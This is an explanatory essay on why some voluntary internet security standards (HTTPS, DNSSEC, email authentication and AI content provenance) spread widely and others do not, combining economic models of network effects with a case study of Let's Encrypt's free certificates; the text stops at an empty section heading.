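# How voluntary security standards reach critical mass: HTTPS, DNSSEC, email authentication and AI content provenance

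## What the standards do and what critical mass means

A voluntary standard is a published technical specification that no law requires anyone to use, at least at first. Much of the internet's security depends on such standards, but some are used far more widely than others. HTTPS encrypts web traffic and proves the identity of the site. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser at 95 to 99%. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the records that translate domain names into network addresses. In 2025, after twenty years, it covered about 7% of domains, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

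Email authentication is somewhere in between. It consists of three records, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which a domain publishes so that receivers can tell whether mail in its name is authorised. Many domains publish them, but the Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks internet technology, found in 2026 that only 46.9% of popular domains with a DMARC record ask receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the check.

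The newest standards concern provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or changed. Content Credentials are signed provenance data in a format published by C2PA, an industry coalition. Watermarks, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, are signals hidden in the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had already watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, but this figure doesn't measure how many viewers learned about the content's provenance.

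These figures measure different things. The HTTPS figure counts page loads, so busy sites weigh heavily in it. The DMARC figure counts only domains that had already published a record. The DNSSEC figure counts domains, so it reflects what their operators chose. A second, much higher DNSSEC figure gives the share of users' queries that pass through a server that checks signatures. CircleID, an internet industry site, points out that this figure mostly reflects which server an internet provider picked for its customers.

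### Signatures and certificates

HTTPS, DNSSEC, DKIM and Content Credentials all rely on public-key signatures. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation σ = Sign(sk, x) for signing, where sk is the private key, x is the content and σ is the signature. Anyone with the public key pk can then run Verify(pk, x, σ), which returns true or false. A signature made with the matching private key practically always passes. The check fails if anyone alters the content, and someone who has the public key and a signed message still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message.

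This does not show whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties the key to a name, such as that of a website or product. A certificate authority (CA) checks the applicant and issues the certificate, and the program that verifies it keeps a list of the CAs it accepts. C2PA uses the same type of certificate as the web, but C2PA (2025) explains that it keeps its own trust list to control who can issue credentials for media. DNSSEC and DKIM rely on the domain name system instead of CAs to tie keys to names.

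### A page, a lookup and an email

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser connects to the server, which sends its certificate. The browser checks that the certificate names the site the customer asked for, that it has not expired, and that its signature leads back to a CA on the browser's list. The server proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. Both sides then agree on a fresh secret key and encrypt everything that follows. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

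Without HTTPS, anyone on the network path can read or replace the page. An attacker needs only one insecure page load to send the user somewhere harmful, as Thompson and colleagues note, and the software to do so is easy to get. Encrypting only the sensitive pages was not enough. *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018) recounts that in 2010 a browser extension called Firesheep let anyone in a coffee shop take over strangers' Facebook sessions, because sites encrypted the login but then sent the cookie that identified the user unencrypted. HTTPS protects only the connection, so a swindler who registers a domain name resembling a bank's can still get a valid certificate for it.

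Before any of this, the customer's device had to find the server. It sent the bank's domain name to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up addresses for users. Internet providers run most of these, and some people use a public one such as Google Public DNS or Quad9. The resolver asks the servers that hold the domain's records and passes back the answer. ICANN's *DNSSEC*, an explainer from the body that coordinates domain names, says that in the original design the resolver can check only that a reply seems to come from the address it queried, and attackers can forge that address. A resolver that accepts a forged reply also stores it and gives it to other users.

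With DNSSEC, the domain's owner signs the records. The resolver fetches the records, the signature and the domain's public key. To trust the key of icann.org, the resolver needs confirmation from the org domain above it, and to trust org's key it needs confirmation from the root of the system, whose key it already holds. If the signature is valid, the resolver sends the answer to the device; otherwise, it discards the answer and returns an error. The same error code has other meanings, and most programs cannot find out the result of the check, according to RIPE NCC (2021), APNIC's European counterpart. DNSSEC also does not encrypt the lookup or protect the traffic that follows, and the resolver cannot check records that the owner has not signed.

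Now the bank sends the customer an email. The receiving server runs up to three tests, and Tatang, Zettl and Holz (2021), in *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication*, show why one or two of them are not enough:

- SPF is a list of the network addresses that may send mail for a domain. The receiver compares the sending server with the list. But it looks up the domain in the return address that mail servers exchange, which can differ from the "From" line that people read. A forger can put a domain of their own in the first and the bank's in the second.
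- DKIM is a signature over the message, with the public key in the domain's own records. A forger can simply leave it out, and the receiver cannot tell whether the bank normally signs.
- DMARC requires that SPF or DKIM pass for a domain that matches the visible "From" line. The owner also states what receivers should do with failing mail: nothing ("none"), put it in the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject").

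The last two settings are enforcement policies. With "none", forged mail still arrives, though the owner can get reports about it. The most common DMARC record in the Internet Society's data contains only the "none" setting, without a request for reports. In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's core protocols, moved DMARC onto its standards track and added a policy for mail from subdomains that do not exist, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Even a strict policy does not stop mail from a look-alike domain or from a real account that a criminal has taken over.

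### An AI-generated image

Finally, someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social network. OpenAI adds both a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials to such images. It has to add the watermark first, because changing the pixels later would invalidate the signed Content Credentials.

C2PA calls the block of signed data a manifest, and it has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as that a generative AI tool created it. The claim connects those statements to the signer, and the signature makes any later change to them detectable. One required assertion, the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash of the content, a short number that changes if anyone alters it. A program that supports the standard recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's CA on the trust list. C2PA expects the program to then show the viewer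 a badge or icon.

Uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can remove or break a picture's manifest, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. A viewer who sees no badge can upload the picture to OpenAI's verification page, which checks separately for a manifest and a SynthID watermark. A sample response in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows a trusted manifest issued by OpenAI and no SynthID watermark. After a screenshot, one would expect a watermark but no manifest. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the picture may have lost both.

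### Signed metadata and watermarks

The two signals are used together because they fail in different ways. A manifest can hold a detailed history, including the earlier files that went into a composite and the validation results for each. Anyone can check it, and nobody can forge it without a signing key. But its link to the content is weak, and Fairoze and colleagues call it trivial to detach a manifest from any image.

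A watermark is part of the image and so travels with it. Gowal and colleagues describe SynthID as two neural networks, an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder turns an image x into a marked image f(x), under the constraint d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where d measures the visible difference and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. In training, the developers apply random everyday edits τ, such as cropping or compression, and adjust both networks so that g still detects the mark in the edited image τ(f(x)) but does not detect one in unmarked images. A smaller ε makes the mark harder to see but also easier to lose. Adding information to the mark involves a similar trade-off. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or seventeen characters of plain text, which is enough for an identifier but hardly for a history of the image.

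A watermark detector's result is also statistical. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the detector wrongly flags one unmarked image in a thousand. The owner cannot safely make the detector public, because attackers could use it to practise removing or forging the watermark. Fairoze and colleagues found no existing scheme that survives everyday edits, resists forgery and allows public checking all at once.

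Provenance is even harder to establish for text, because copied text has no file to hold a manifest and a watermark can only influence the model's choice of words. OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, in the 24 official languages of the EU. At a false-positive rate of 1% and before any strengthening, OpenAI detected the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish samples and 42.2% of Romanian ones.

For images, video and audio, a watermark can contain an identifier that a checking program uses to find a stored copy of a lost manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), describes this combination of watermark and manifest as the most promising route to reliable results.

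Neither signal shows that what a picture depicts is true. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, and a real photograph of last year's flood can carry valid credentials under a false caption. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A signal from an AI tool indicates only that the tool processed the file. The tool may have generated the whole picture or just removed a lamp post.

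### Four roles

Each of these standards needs someone to attach the signal, someone to carry it, someone to check it, and someone to act on the result or show it to the user. The table lists typical firms in each role.

| Standard | Attaches | Carries | Checks | Acts or shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Website operators, with a certificate from a CA such as Let's Encrypt | Internet providers such as Comcast | Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox | The same browser, by a warning |
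| DNSSEC | Domain owners, often through a DNS host such as Cloudflare | Registries such as Verisign (.com), which publish the link to the domain's key | Resolvers run by internet providers, Google or Quad9 | The same resolver, by withholding the answer |
| SPF, DKIM, DMARC | Domain owners and their email services | Mail relays and mailing lists such as Google Groups | Mailbox providers such as Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook | The same provider, guided by the owner's policy |
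| Content Credentials, watermarks | AI developers such as OpenAI and Google; camera makers such as Nikon and Leica | Social platforms such as Facebook and X; messaging apps | Platforms that choose to; verification pages such as OpenAI's | Platforms, by a label; then the viewer |

In HTTPS, DNSSEC and email authentication, the program that checks the signal also acts on it. With HTTPS, a carrier that tampers with the connection sets off a warning. With content provenance, by contrast, the social platform carries the file and usually decides whether to check it and what to show. If the platform discards the manifest, the viewer sees no sign that anything is wrong.

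Browser makers, mailbox providers and social platforms are gatekeepers, firms that others must go through to reach users. A gatekeeper can change the behaviour of a great many people with one decision, but it can also do nothing while everyone else adopts a standard.

### Critical mass and end-to-end coverage

Some standards have a network effect, meaning that the benefit of adopting them grows with the number of others who have adopted them. A platform has little reason to read Content Credentials if few files carry them, and a camera maker has little reason to add them if no platform reads them. If the network effect is strong enough, a standard may reach critical mass, the share of adopters beyond which adoption continues to grow without new pushes.

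Growth alone is weak evidence of critical mass, since a gatekeeper may be driving it. It also matters which measure is growing. Publication of DMARC records jumped after Google and Yahoo set rules for bulk senders in 2024, but the Internet Society found that the share of those records with an enforcement policy slipped slightly in 2026. A standard can also reach critical mass without everyone eventually adopting it. HTTPS use levelled off around 2020, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that the remaining insecure page loads would persist indefinitely unless browsers did more.

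What protects or informs a user is end-to-end coverage, the share of all cases in which the signal is attached, arrives intact, is checked and is acted on. To get it, multiply the success rates of the four steps. Take 1,000 AI-generated images and suppose, with invented numbers, that each step works half the time. Developers attach credentials to 500 images. Of these, 250 arrive intact, platforms check 125, and viewers see a result for about 62:

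0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

If every developer attached credentials to every image, coverage would rise to only 12.5%. Each rate in the product must be measured among the images that passed the previous step. If half of images start with credentials, and the half of platforms that preserve them also always check and display them, the last two rates are 100% and coverage is 25%. Coverage can therefore depend as much on how adopters are distributed across the steps as on how many there are.

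In HTTPS the last three rates are close to 100% because the browser checks every certificate it receives and acts on the result. Coverage therefore depends almost entirely on how many sites adopt HTTPS. A Content Credential, by contrast, depends on a different firm's decision at nearly every step.

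## Working out who gains from adopting first

Websites, mail senders and the firms that attach, carry or check a signal each weigh their own costs and benefits. Economists first worked out the consequences of such separate decisions by studying telephones. In *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974), Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, asked how a telephone company could launch a video calling service.

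A video phone is useless to the only person who has one. An empty network is therefore a stable outcome at any price above zero, even when a large group would gladly subscribe together. In Rohlfs's main example, people differ in how much they would pay if everyone else subscribed, and the amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 100. When only a share f of the population subscribes, each person is willing to pay only that fraction of their full amount. If the keenest people join first, exactly a share f will want the service at a price of

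p = 100 × f × (1 − f)

At a price of 16, the service has two equilibrium values of f, 20% and 80%. Below 20%, some subscribers find the service not worth 16 and leave, which makes it worth less to the rest, until nobody is left. Above 20%, the service grows by itself until it reaches 80%, so 20% is the critical mass at that price. Growth stops at 80% because the remaining fifth would pay less than 20 for a full network, and therefore less than 16 for one with 80% of the population. At a price of 9, the critical mass falls to 10%. Above 25, the service cannot survive. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, notes that it would then collapse even if everyone started with a subscription and most of them thought it worth the price. At a price of 30, for example, 30% of people would leave at once, their departure would drive out another 13%, and so on down to zero.

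Rohlfs suggested two ways to start such a service. The company could give it away to a selected group for a limited time, or start with a low price and raise it as the network grew. Rohlfs warned that the giveaway has to be big enough to reach critical mass, or demand falls back to zero and the company has wasted its money.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, split a product's value into what a buyer would pay for it if it had no other users and an amount that grows with the size of the network the buyer expects. These two parts are enough for a simple model of security standards.

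### The tipping point

Let k be the full cost to one adopter, including staff time and the risk of breaking something. The stand-alone benefit s is what the adopter gets even if nobody else adopts. The network benefit is n times x, where x is the share of others who have adopted and n is the benefit when all of them have. Adoption pays when

s + nx ≥ k

Solving for x gives the tipping point:

x* = (k − s) / n

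Suppose that k = 100, s = 20 and n = 160, in any unit. Then x* is 80/160, or 50%. The first adopter gets a benefit of 20 at a cost of 100. When 40% have adopted, the benefit is 84, still less than the cost. At 60% it is 116, so adopting is worthwhile. If everyone adopted, each would get a benefit of 180 at a cost of 100, but nobody gains by adopting first. Ozment and Schechter (2006) call this the bootstrapping problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*.

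The table shows the result of changing one or more of the numbers. A penalty for staying out counts towards s, because adopters avoid it no matter how few of them there are.

| Change | k | s | n | Tipping point | First adopter's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 160 | 50% | −80 |
| Cost cut to 40 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 12.5% | −20 |
| Penalty of 60 for staying out | 100 | 80 | 160 | 12.5% | −20 |
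| Both | 40 | 80 | 160 | None | +40 |
| Network benefit doubled | 100 | 20 | 320 | 25% | −80 |

The cost cut and the penalty have the same effect on the tipping point, but the cut needs a funder, while the penalty falls on everyone who stays out. That includes people for whom adoption would never be worthwhile, and Ozment and Schechter expect them to resist unless someone covers their costs. Doubling the network benefit doesn't help the first adopter, who has no network yet. With the cost cut and the penalty together, the first adopter gains even if nobody else adopts, so no threshold remains.

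Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reached a similar conclusion from cases instead of a model. They compared eight technologies for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical development. They found that early success depended most on meeting a real need and on early adopters gaining something even though the rest of the internet has not followed, which they call incremental deployability. Technical quality mattered much less. They write that many successful protocols would not pass the internet engineers' own review today.

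A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. If it cuts k to 40 and adoption passes 50% before the money runs out, adoption continues at the full cost of 100. If the subsidy ends when adoption is at 30%, the outcome depends on whether it covered a recurring cost or a one-off cost. Rohlfs's subscribers paid every month and would leave. But if 70 of the 100 is one-off set-up work, existing adopters face a running cost of only 30, and staying is worthwhile for them as long as at least 6.25% of others stay too. New adopters would still need adoption to be at 50%. A standard that runs by itself after set-up is therefore easier to keep alive than one that needs regular attention.

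### Honest senders who do not sign

Standards that prove who sent something have an extra problem, already visible in DKIM. The receiver of an unsigned message cannot tell whether the sender normally signs. Ozment and Schechter point out that the receiver must then either accept every forgery or reject all mail from senders who do not sign. Even if 95% of genuine messages were signed, rejecting the rest would lose one genuine message in twenty.

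For the receiver, then, k includes what it loses by cutting off everyone who has not adopted. That loss is greatest at the start and shrinks as adoption grows, so the tipping point for acting on a check comes well after the point at which checking would otherwise be worthwhile.

The problem goes away if the receiver can find out reliably whether the sender signs. SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, keeps a record of which servers have proved their identity before. This works because people mostly return to the same few servers. In DNSSEC, the parent domain's records show whether the domain below it has signed its own. A DMARC enforcement policy does a similar job for email. The web had no equivalent in 2006. Browsers tried the insecure version of a site first, and users had to notice for themselves whether security was on, which Ozment and Schechter say most could not do.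 The problem is harder for images, because someone looking at a picture without credentials does not know whose policy to look up.

### Levers that change each term

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to overcome the bootstrapping problem: a mandate for everyone, a mandate for some, bundling with something useful, adoption inside one organisation, coordination between organisations, and subsidy. In the model, these lower k, raise s, or change n and x.

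Subsidies and automation lower the **cost of adoption (k)**. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security was paying for free DNSSEC software, and Let's Encrypt later issued free certificates for HTTPS. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) studies how operators are using a new standard for setting up DNSSEC automatically. An EU-funded project described by NLnet, a Dutch foundation, adds the method to widely used server software.

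Free software can matter more to adoption than better engineering. Thaler and Aboba report that many credit free software for the victory of IPv4, the internet's basic addressing system, over IPX, an arguably better-designed rival from the company Novell. But free software does not remove every cost. Edward Lewis, who was on the team that designed DNSSEC, writes in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that the economics still worked against it after registries had offered financial incentives and free tools were available.

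Adoption is easiest when it requires no decision. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a later review for the same board, describes ECN, a feature that lets routers signal congestion without dropping data. In the early 2000s, ECN made some home routers crash, and deployment stalled. Later in the decade, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default when the other side requested it, but did not request it themselves. This carried almost no risk. Support among the top million web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014. For ECN to be used, however, users' devices still had to start requesting it, and routers had to start marking traffic.

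A designer can raise the **stand-alone benefit (s)** by building in something useful from the first day. Network address translation, which lets a household or office share one internet address, solved a pressing problem for whoever installed it and needed nobody else's cooperation. Thaler and Aboba also cite WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi. It was badly designed, but it spread widely because the owner of a wireless network could switch it on alone and there was no alternative.

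Penalties change the same term. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and by 2006 it was common among shops and banks but not much beyond them. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates when .com alone had 40 million domain names. A mandate on some adopters raises x, but a blog gains little from shops having certificates. Browser warnings and Gmail's sender rules are later penalties that apply to far more adopters.

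A mandate or tax break can also be too weak to matter. Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, the successor to IPv4, and Japan and South Korea offered tax breaks. Thaler found that few of these measures were strong enough to drive significant deployment.

**Working on the network (n and x).** Large players can cross the threshold together. A website that switched on IPv6 before its competitors risked losing visitors with faulty equipment to them. The Internet Society therefore arranged World IPv6 Day, when competing firms planned to switch it on together for the day. Some found no problems and left it on. At the World IPv6 Launch that followed, content providers committed to enabling it permanently, and large internet providers committed to enabling it for at least 1% of their users. Thaler credits the launch's success largely to the Internet Society getting competitors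 to move at the same time. The joint date worked partly through k, since nobody had to risk going first.

An organisation can also benefit from adopting a technology alone, because its own offices and machines form a network. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH spread because an employer could replace the older login tools on all its machines and get almost the full benefit at once. Use inside firms does not always spread outside them. Firms use IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, to connect staff to the office, but Ozment and Schechter found that this had not led others to adopt it, so it still had almost no users outside firms.

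### Five adopters on their own

Thaler and Aboba advise looking for a clear net gain at each organisation that has to change something. The total benefit to society can be large even when one necessary participant loses. It also helps to ask who suffers from the system's errors, because the risk of errors is part of k only for those who bear it.

**A website** depends very little on what other websites do. Browsers can already check certificates, so even the first site to adopt HTTPS protects its visitors. The decision is therefore mostly a comparison of s with k. In 2006 a certificate cost from $20 to almost $1,000, and encryption used a lot of computing power. A shop had reason to pay, but the owner of a hobby site did not, since the benefit went to visitors who were not paying for anything. Errors hurt the site itself, because browsers turn its visitors away if its certificate expires.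 There is still an indirect network effect, because as more sites adopt HTTPS, browser makers can warn users about the rest while disturbing fewer harmless sites.

A domain owner considering DNSSEC depends on resolver operators. Ozment and Schechter compare the two sides to video rental shops and owners of video recorders, each of which needs the other. In an analysis of the Dutch market, Bakker noted that only one in five access providers there supported DNSSEC at the time, and that one missing link reduces the benefit of the whole chain. The owner pays for managing keys and gets little visible benefit, particularly if the site already has HTTPS. A major drawback is that an error can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, which harms the owner's customers as well as the owner.

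A mail sender decides separately whether to publish a DMARC record and whether to enforce it. Publishing a record with the policy set to "none" takes little work and cannot block any mail. Enforcement takes much more, because the sender must first find every service that sends mail in its name, and a forgotten service may have its invoices or newsletters blocked. Much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have received forged mail. A bank that criminals often impersonate still gains a good deal from enforcement, but a small firm that nobody impersonates gains almost nothing. Gmail's rules for bulk senders made delivery depend on having a record but left enforcement to the sender, which fits the pattern of many published records and much less enforcement.

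**An AI developer** pays to build a system for marking images, after which each additional image should cost little to mark. Most of the benefit goes to viewers and platforms, who are often not the developer's customers, and some customers would prefer unmarked pictures. The developer benefits mainly through its reputation and, where the law requires marking, by complying. If only one developer marks its images, an unmarked image could still be AI-made, so marking becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. It also becomes more useful as more platforms read the marks. Google is in a better position than most developers because it can read its own watermarks on YouTube and in its search engine. Errors mostly harm outsiders, such as a photographer whose genuine picture a detector labels as AI-made. Because these people may have no dealings with the developer, it has less incentive to prevent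 such mistakes.

A camera maker has to protect a signing key inside every device and choose the hardware well before anyone buys it. Most buyers will see no benefit until the platforms where they post pictures display the credentials. News photographers may benefit sooner, because an agency may want proof of origin even if the public never sees it. Thaler and Aboba recommend looking for a niche like this, where the technology is compelling without wide adoption. The worst error is a flaw that lets someone sign a fake. Viewers who trust the brand would believe the fake, and once it was exposed they would trust the credentials of honest photographers with the same camera less.

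### Where the model misleads

The formula assumes that all adopters are alike, which makes the outcome all or nothing. In Rohlfs's example people differ, and adoption can settle at levels such as 80%. Who adopts also matters. Rohlfs considered a population of separate groups whose members communicate only with each other. Each group then has its own critical mass, and the overall share of adopters is a poor guide to whether any group has reached it. The smallest network that can sustain itself may be two people who call each other often, and Rohlfs thought such pairs largely explained the early growth of the telephone. By the same reasoning, a news agency and the newspapers that buy its pictures could keep a provenance standard going while it remained rare on social media.

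Expectations can matter as much as the current value of x. Ozment and Schechter assume that people can wait and then adopt at once, which suits a service that a provider can switch on. Katz and Shapiro assume that buyers must decide first, so they have to guess how large the network will be. If everyone expects a product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it will dominate. Schmalensee points out that these guesses matter most when a choice is expensive to reverse. A camera maker committing to new hardware has to predict what platforms will do in several years, while a website owner can reverse a decision next week.

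Gatekeepers also choose x strategically. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility with rivals, even when it would benefit society, because they would lose an advantage. Firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. A dominant platform may therefore be reluctant to support a shared standard, although OpenAI's use of Google's watermark shows that large rivals sometimes choose the same system.

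Such motives can be overstated, however. Ozment and Schechter were not convinced by a claim that Verisign would hesitate to sign .com because DNSSEC might replace the certificates it also sold, since competition had already made basic certificates a cheap commodity. According to the estimates Lewis gives, operators have now signed over 90% of the root, top-level and other infrastructure zones, but less than 10% of those further down, so resistance by registries can't be what is holding DNSSEC back today.

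The model's inputs are also hard to estimate honestly. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort an analysis of incentives, citing some early IPv6 advocates who exaggerated its benefits and led part of their audience to conclude that the protocol itself lacked credibility. Ozment and Schechter themselves expected that subsidised software, a US government mandate for its own agencies and bundling with other standards would together spread DNSSEC widely, though they were unsure how fast. Nearly twenty years later, it covered about 7% of domains. One likely reason, found in their own paper, is that two of the bundled standards, SPF and DKIM, were already valuable without DNSSEC, so domain owners could adopt them without it. Bundling raises s only if the adopter cannot get the other product separately.

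Finally, a standard may fail because people have found something better. WAP, an early system for putting web pages on mobile phones, needed special equipment at the phone company and royalties for its patents. It also gave users a poor experience, and it lost to competitors that were easier to deploy. Inter-domain multicast would have let a broadcaster send a single stream across the internet for routers to copy along the way. Every router on the path had to support it, but the benefit went mainly to the applications. The industry sent separate copies instead, which used more bandwidth but didn't need special support from routers. It isn't obvious that a subsidy large enough to rescue either standard would have been well spent.

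It takes time to tell whether a standard is bad or just slow to spread, and Thaler and Aboba suggest allowing five to ten years for an average protocol. DNSSEC has had much longer. Lewis argues that its designers should treat low adoption as a criticism of their work, not just as a reason to promote it more, because many of the operators who have not deployed it understand it well and have reasons for their decision.

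## Cutting the cost of adoption: free certificates for HTTPS

The main obstacle to HTTPS was the expense and work it required of each website. By 2015 the computing power needed for encryption hardly mattered, but websites still had to buy, install and renew certificates. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, many of whom had helped create the free certificate authority of that name, explains how they removed most of that expense and work.

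### Buying a certificate in 2015

The five largest commercial CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name. A wildcard certificate, which also covers subdomains such as shop.example.com, cost $766 on average. The table gives the yearly prices that Aas and colleagues collected.

| CA | One domain, 2015 | One domain, 2019 | Wildcard, 2015 | Wildcard, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
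| GoDaddy | $69 | $79 | $332 | $369 |
| Comodo (later Sectigo) | $76 | $92 | $404 | $422 |
| GeoTrust | $149 | $149 | $499 | $688 |
| DigiCert | $195 | $207 | $595 | $653 |
| Symantec | $399 | $399 | $1,999 | $1,999 |

Browsers treated all basic certificates alike, so visitors to a site with a $399 certificate were no safer than visitors to one with a $69 certificate. CAs set themselves apart with extras such as security scans and warranties, which made prices hard to compare. Symantec charged $597 a year more for a certificate that used a newer type of key. None of the five CAs had cut its prices by 2019, more than three years after free certificates became available to everyone.

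One CA, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for revoking them. This became a problem when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to revoke their certificates because attackers might have stolen the private keys.

The work involved was a second obstacle. The owner had to generate a private key, prepare a formal request, prove control of the domain to the CA, sometimes wait for days, and then edit the server's settings. Even when the CA issued the certificate at once, installing it often took an administrator more than an hour. Many people copied commands from a tutorial without understanding them. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

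The owner had to repeat all this every year or so, and about 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them. A shop that forgot to renew could lose customers because browsers warned visitors about the expired certificate.

### A check without human judgement

Let's Encrypt began as two projects. In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, was designing a way to issue and renew certificates automatically. A team at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was planning a free CA. The two teams combined their projects in 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the resulting CA. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015.

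CAs offer several levels of checking. For the basic level, domain validation, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. For the higher levels, its staff also check business records or other documents, which takes time and judgement. Let's Encrypt offers only domain validation. Research has found that people browsing the web neither notice nor understand the difference between the levels, so sites that use Let's Encrypt lose little.

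A computer can test control of a domain by asking the applicant to change something that only the person running the domain should be able to change. Let's Encrypt's protocol, ACME, makes this test part of an automatic exchange between the CA and a program on the website's server, called a client. EFF's Certbot is one such client. To get a certificate for example.org, it goes through these steps:

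1. **Account key.** The client generates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the CA. It signs its later requests with the private key, so the CA knows that they come from the same account. Nobody needs a password.
2. **Order.** The client sends the CA the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. **Proof of control.** The CA replies with a random value and a choice of tests. In the most common test, the client puts a file containing the value at a set address on example.org, and the CA tries to fetch it. Alternatively, the client can add the value to the domain's DNS records.
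4. **Issue.** Once every name has passed, the client sends a signing request with the public key that the website will use. The CA signs the certificate and returns it, and a client such as Certbot also installs it and adjusts the server's settings.
5. **Renewal.** ACME has no special procedure for renewal. Before the certificate expires, the client simply orders a new one.

In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, clients passed 266 million of these tests, 86% of them by placing a file on the website. Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue a certificate by hand or make exceptions. The CA doesn't need to know who the applicant is, and nobody has to read a document or make a judgment. Each additional certificate therefore costs almost nothing to issue, so Let's Encrypt can provide it for free. Certificates for signing media are harder to automate if the CA has to judge how a product behaves as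 well as who controls a name.

Automation is also more useful when certificates are free. If each certificate cost even a small amount, a client could not renew it without a valid payment card, and an expired card could take the site offline. Aas and colleagues point out that earlier CAs had offered free certificates or some automation, but none had combined the two.

An automatic test can still be wrong. In 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's tests was unsafe on many shared servers, because customers could upload certificates for domains that belonged to others. Let's Encrypt disabled the test at once and later replaced it. An attacker who diverts internet traffic can also intercept the CA's request and answer it in the owner's place. To make this harder, Let's Encrypt checks from several places. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate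 Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports a plan to raise the number of places from five to seven in November 2026.

### Certificates that old browsers accepted

A free certificate is of little use if browsers reject it. A new CA can apply to join browsers' and operating systems' lists of trusted CAs, but an updated list may take years to reach most Android phones. ISRG first tried to buy an existing CA's trusted root key, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but never completed a purchase. Instead, IdenTrust, an established CA, agreed to sign Let's Encrypt's signing certificate, so any browser that trusted IdenTrust would also trust Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt (2025) writes that it could not have launched its public service without this agreement.

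This meant that even the first website to use Let's Encrypt got the full benefit. DANE, published in 2012, also avoids CA fees, by letting a site's owner publish the site's key in DNSSEC-signed records. But sites gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it. By 2019 no major browser did, and hardly any web servers used it. Aas and colleagues consider this bootstrapping problem bigger than DANE's technical flaws.

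### Which sites gained

Aas and colleagues measured the effect of free certificates by combining Let's Encrypt's own records with scans of the internet, public logs of certificates, and data from people using a test version of Firefox. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. It provided the certificates for 58% of the names then reachable over HTTPS.

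Most of these names belonged to small sites. Let's Encrypt served 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular sites, but only 5% of those in the top thousand. It accounted for 3.6% of the new secure connections in the Firefox data. It therefore had a much greater effect on the number of sites with HTTPS than on the share of traffic that its own certificates protected.

The paper also tracks 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 to 20,000. By the end, about 30,000 of the sites used Let's Encrypt, and some of the most popular of these had switched from another CA. Even if all 30,000 had been new to HTTPS, more than 11,000 others must have adopted it using certificates from elsewhere.

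Aas and colleagues conclude that Let's Encrypt was responsible for significant growth in HTTPS. The evidence is strongest for small sites, most of which had no HTTPS before. But the paper has no comparison group of sites that could not get free certificates, and browsers were putting more pressure on websites in the same years, so the paper cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### One decision for millions of sites

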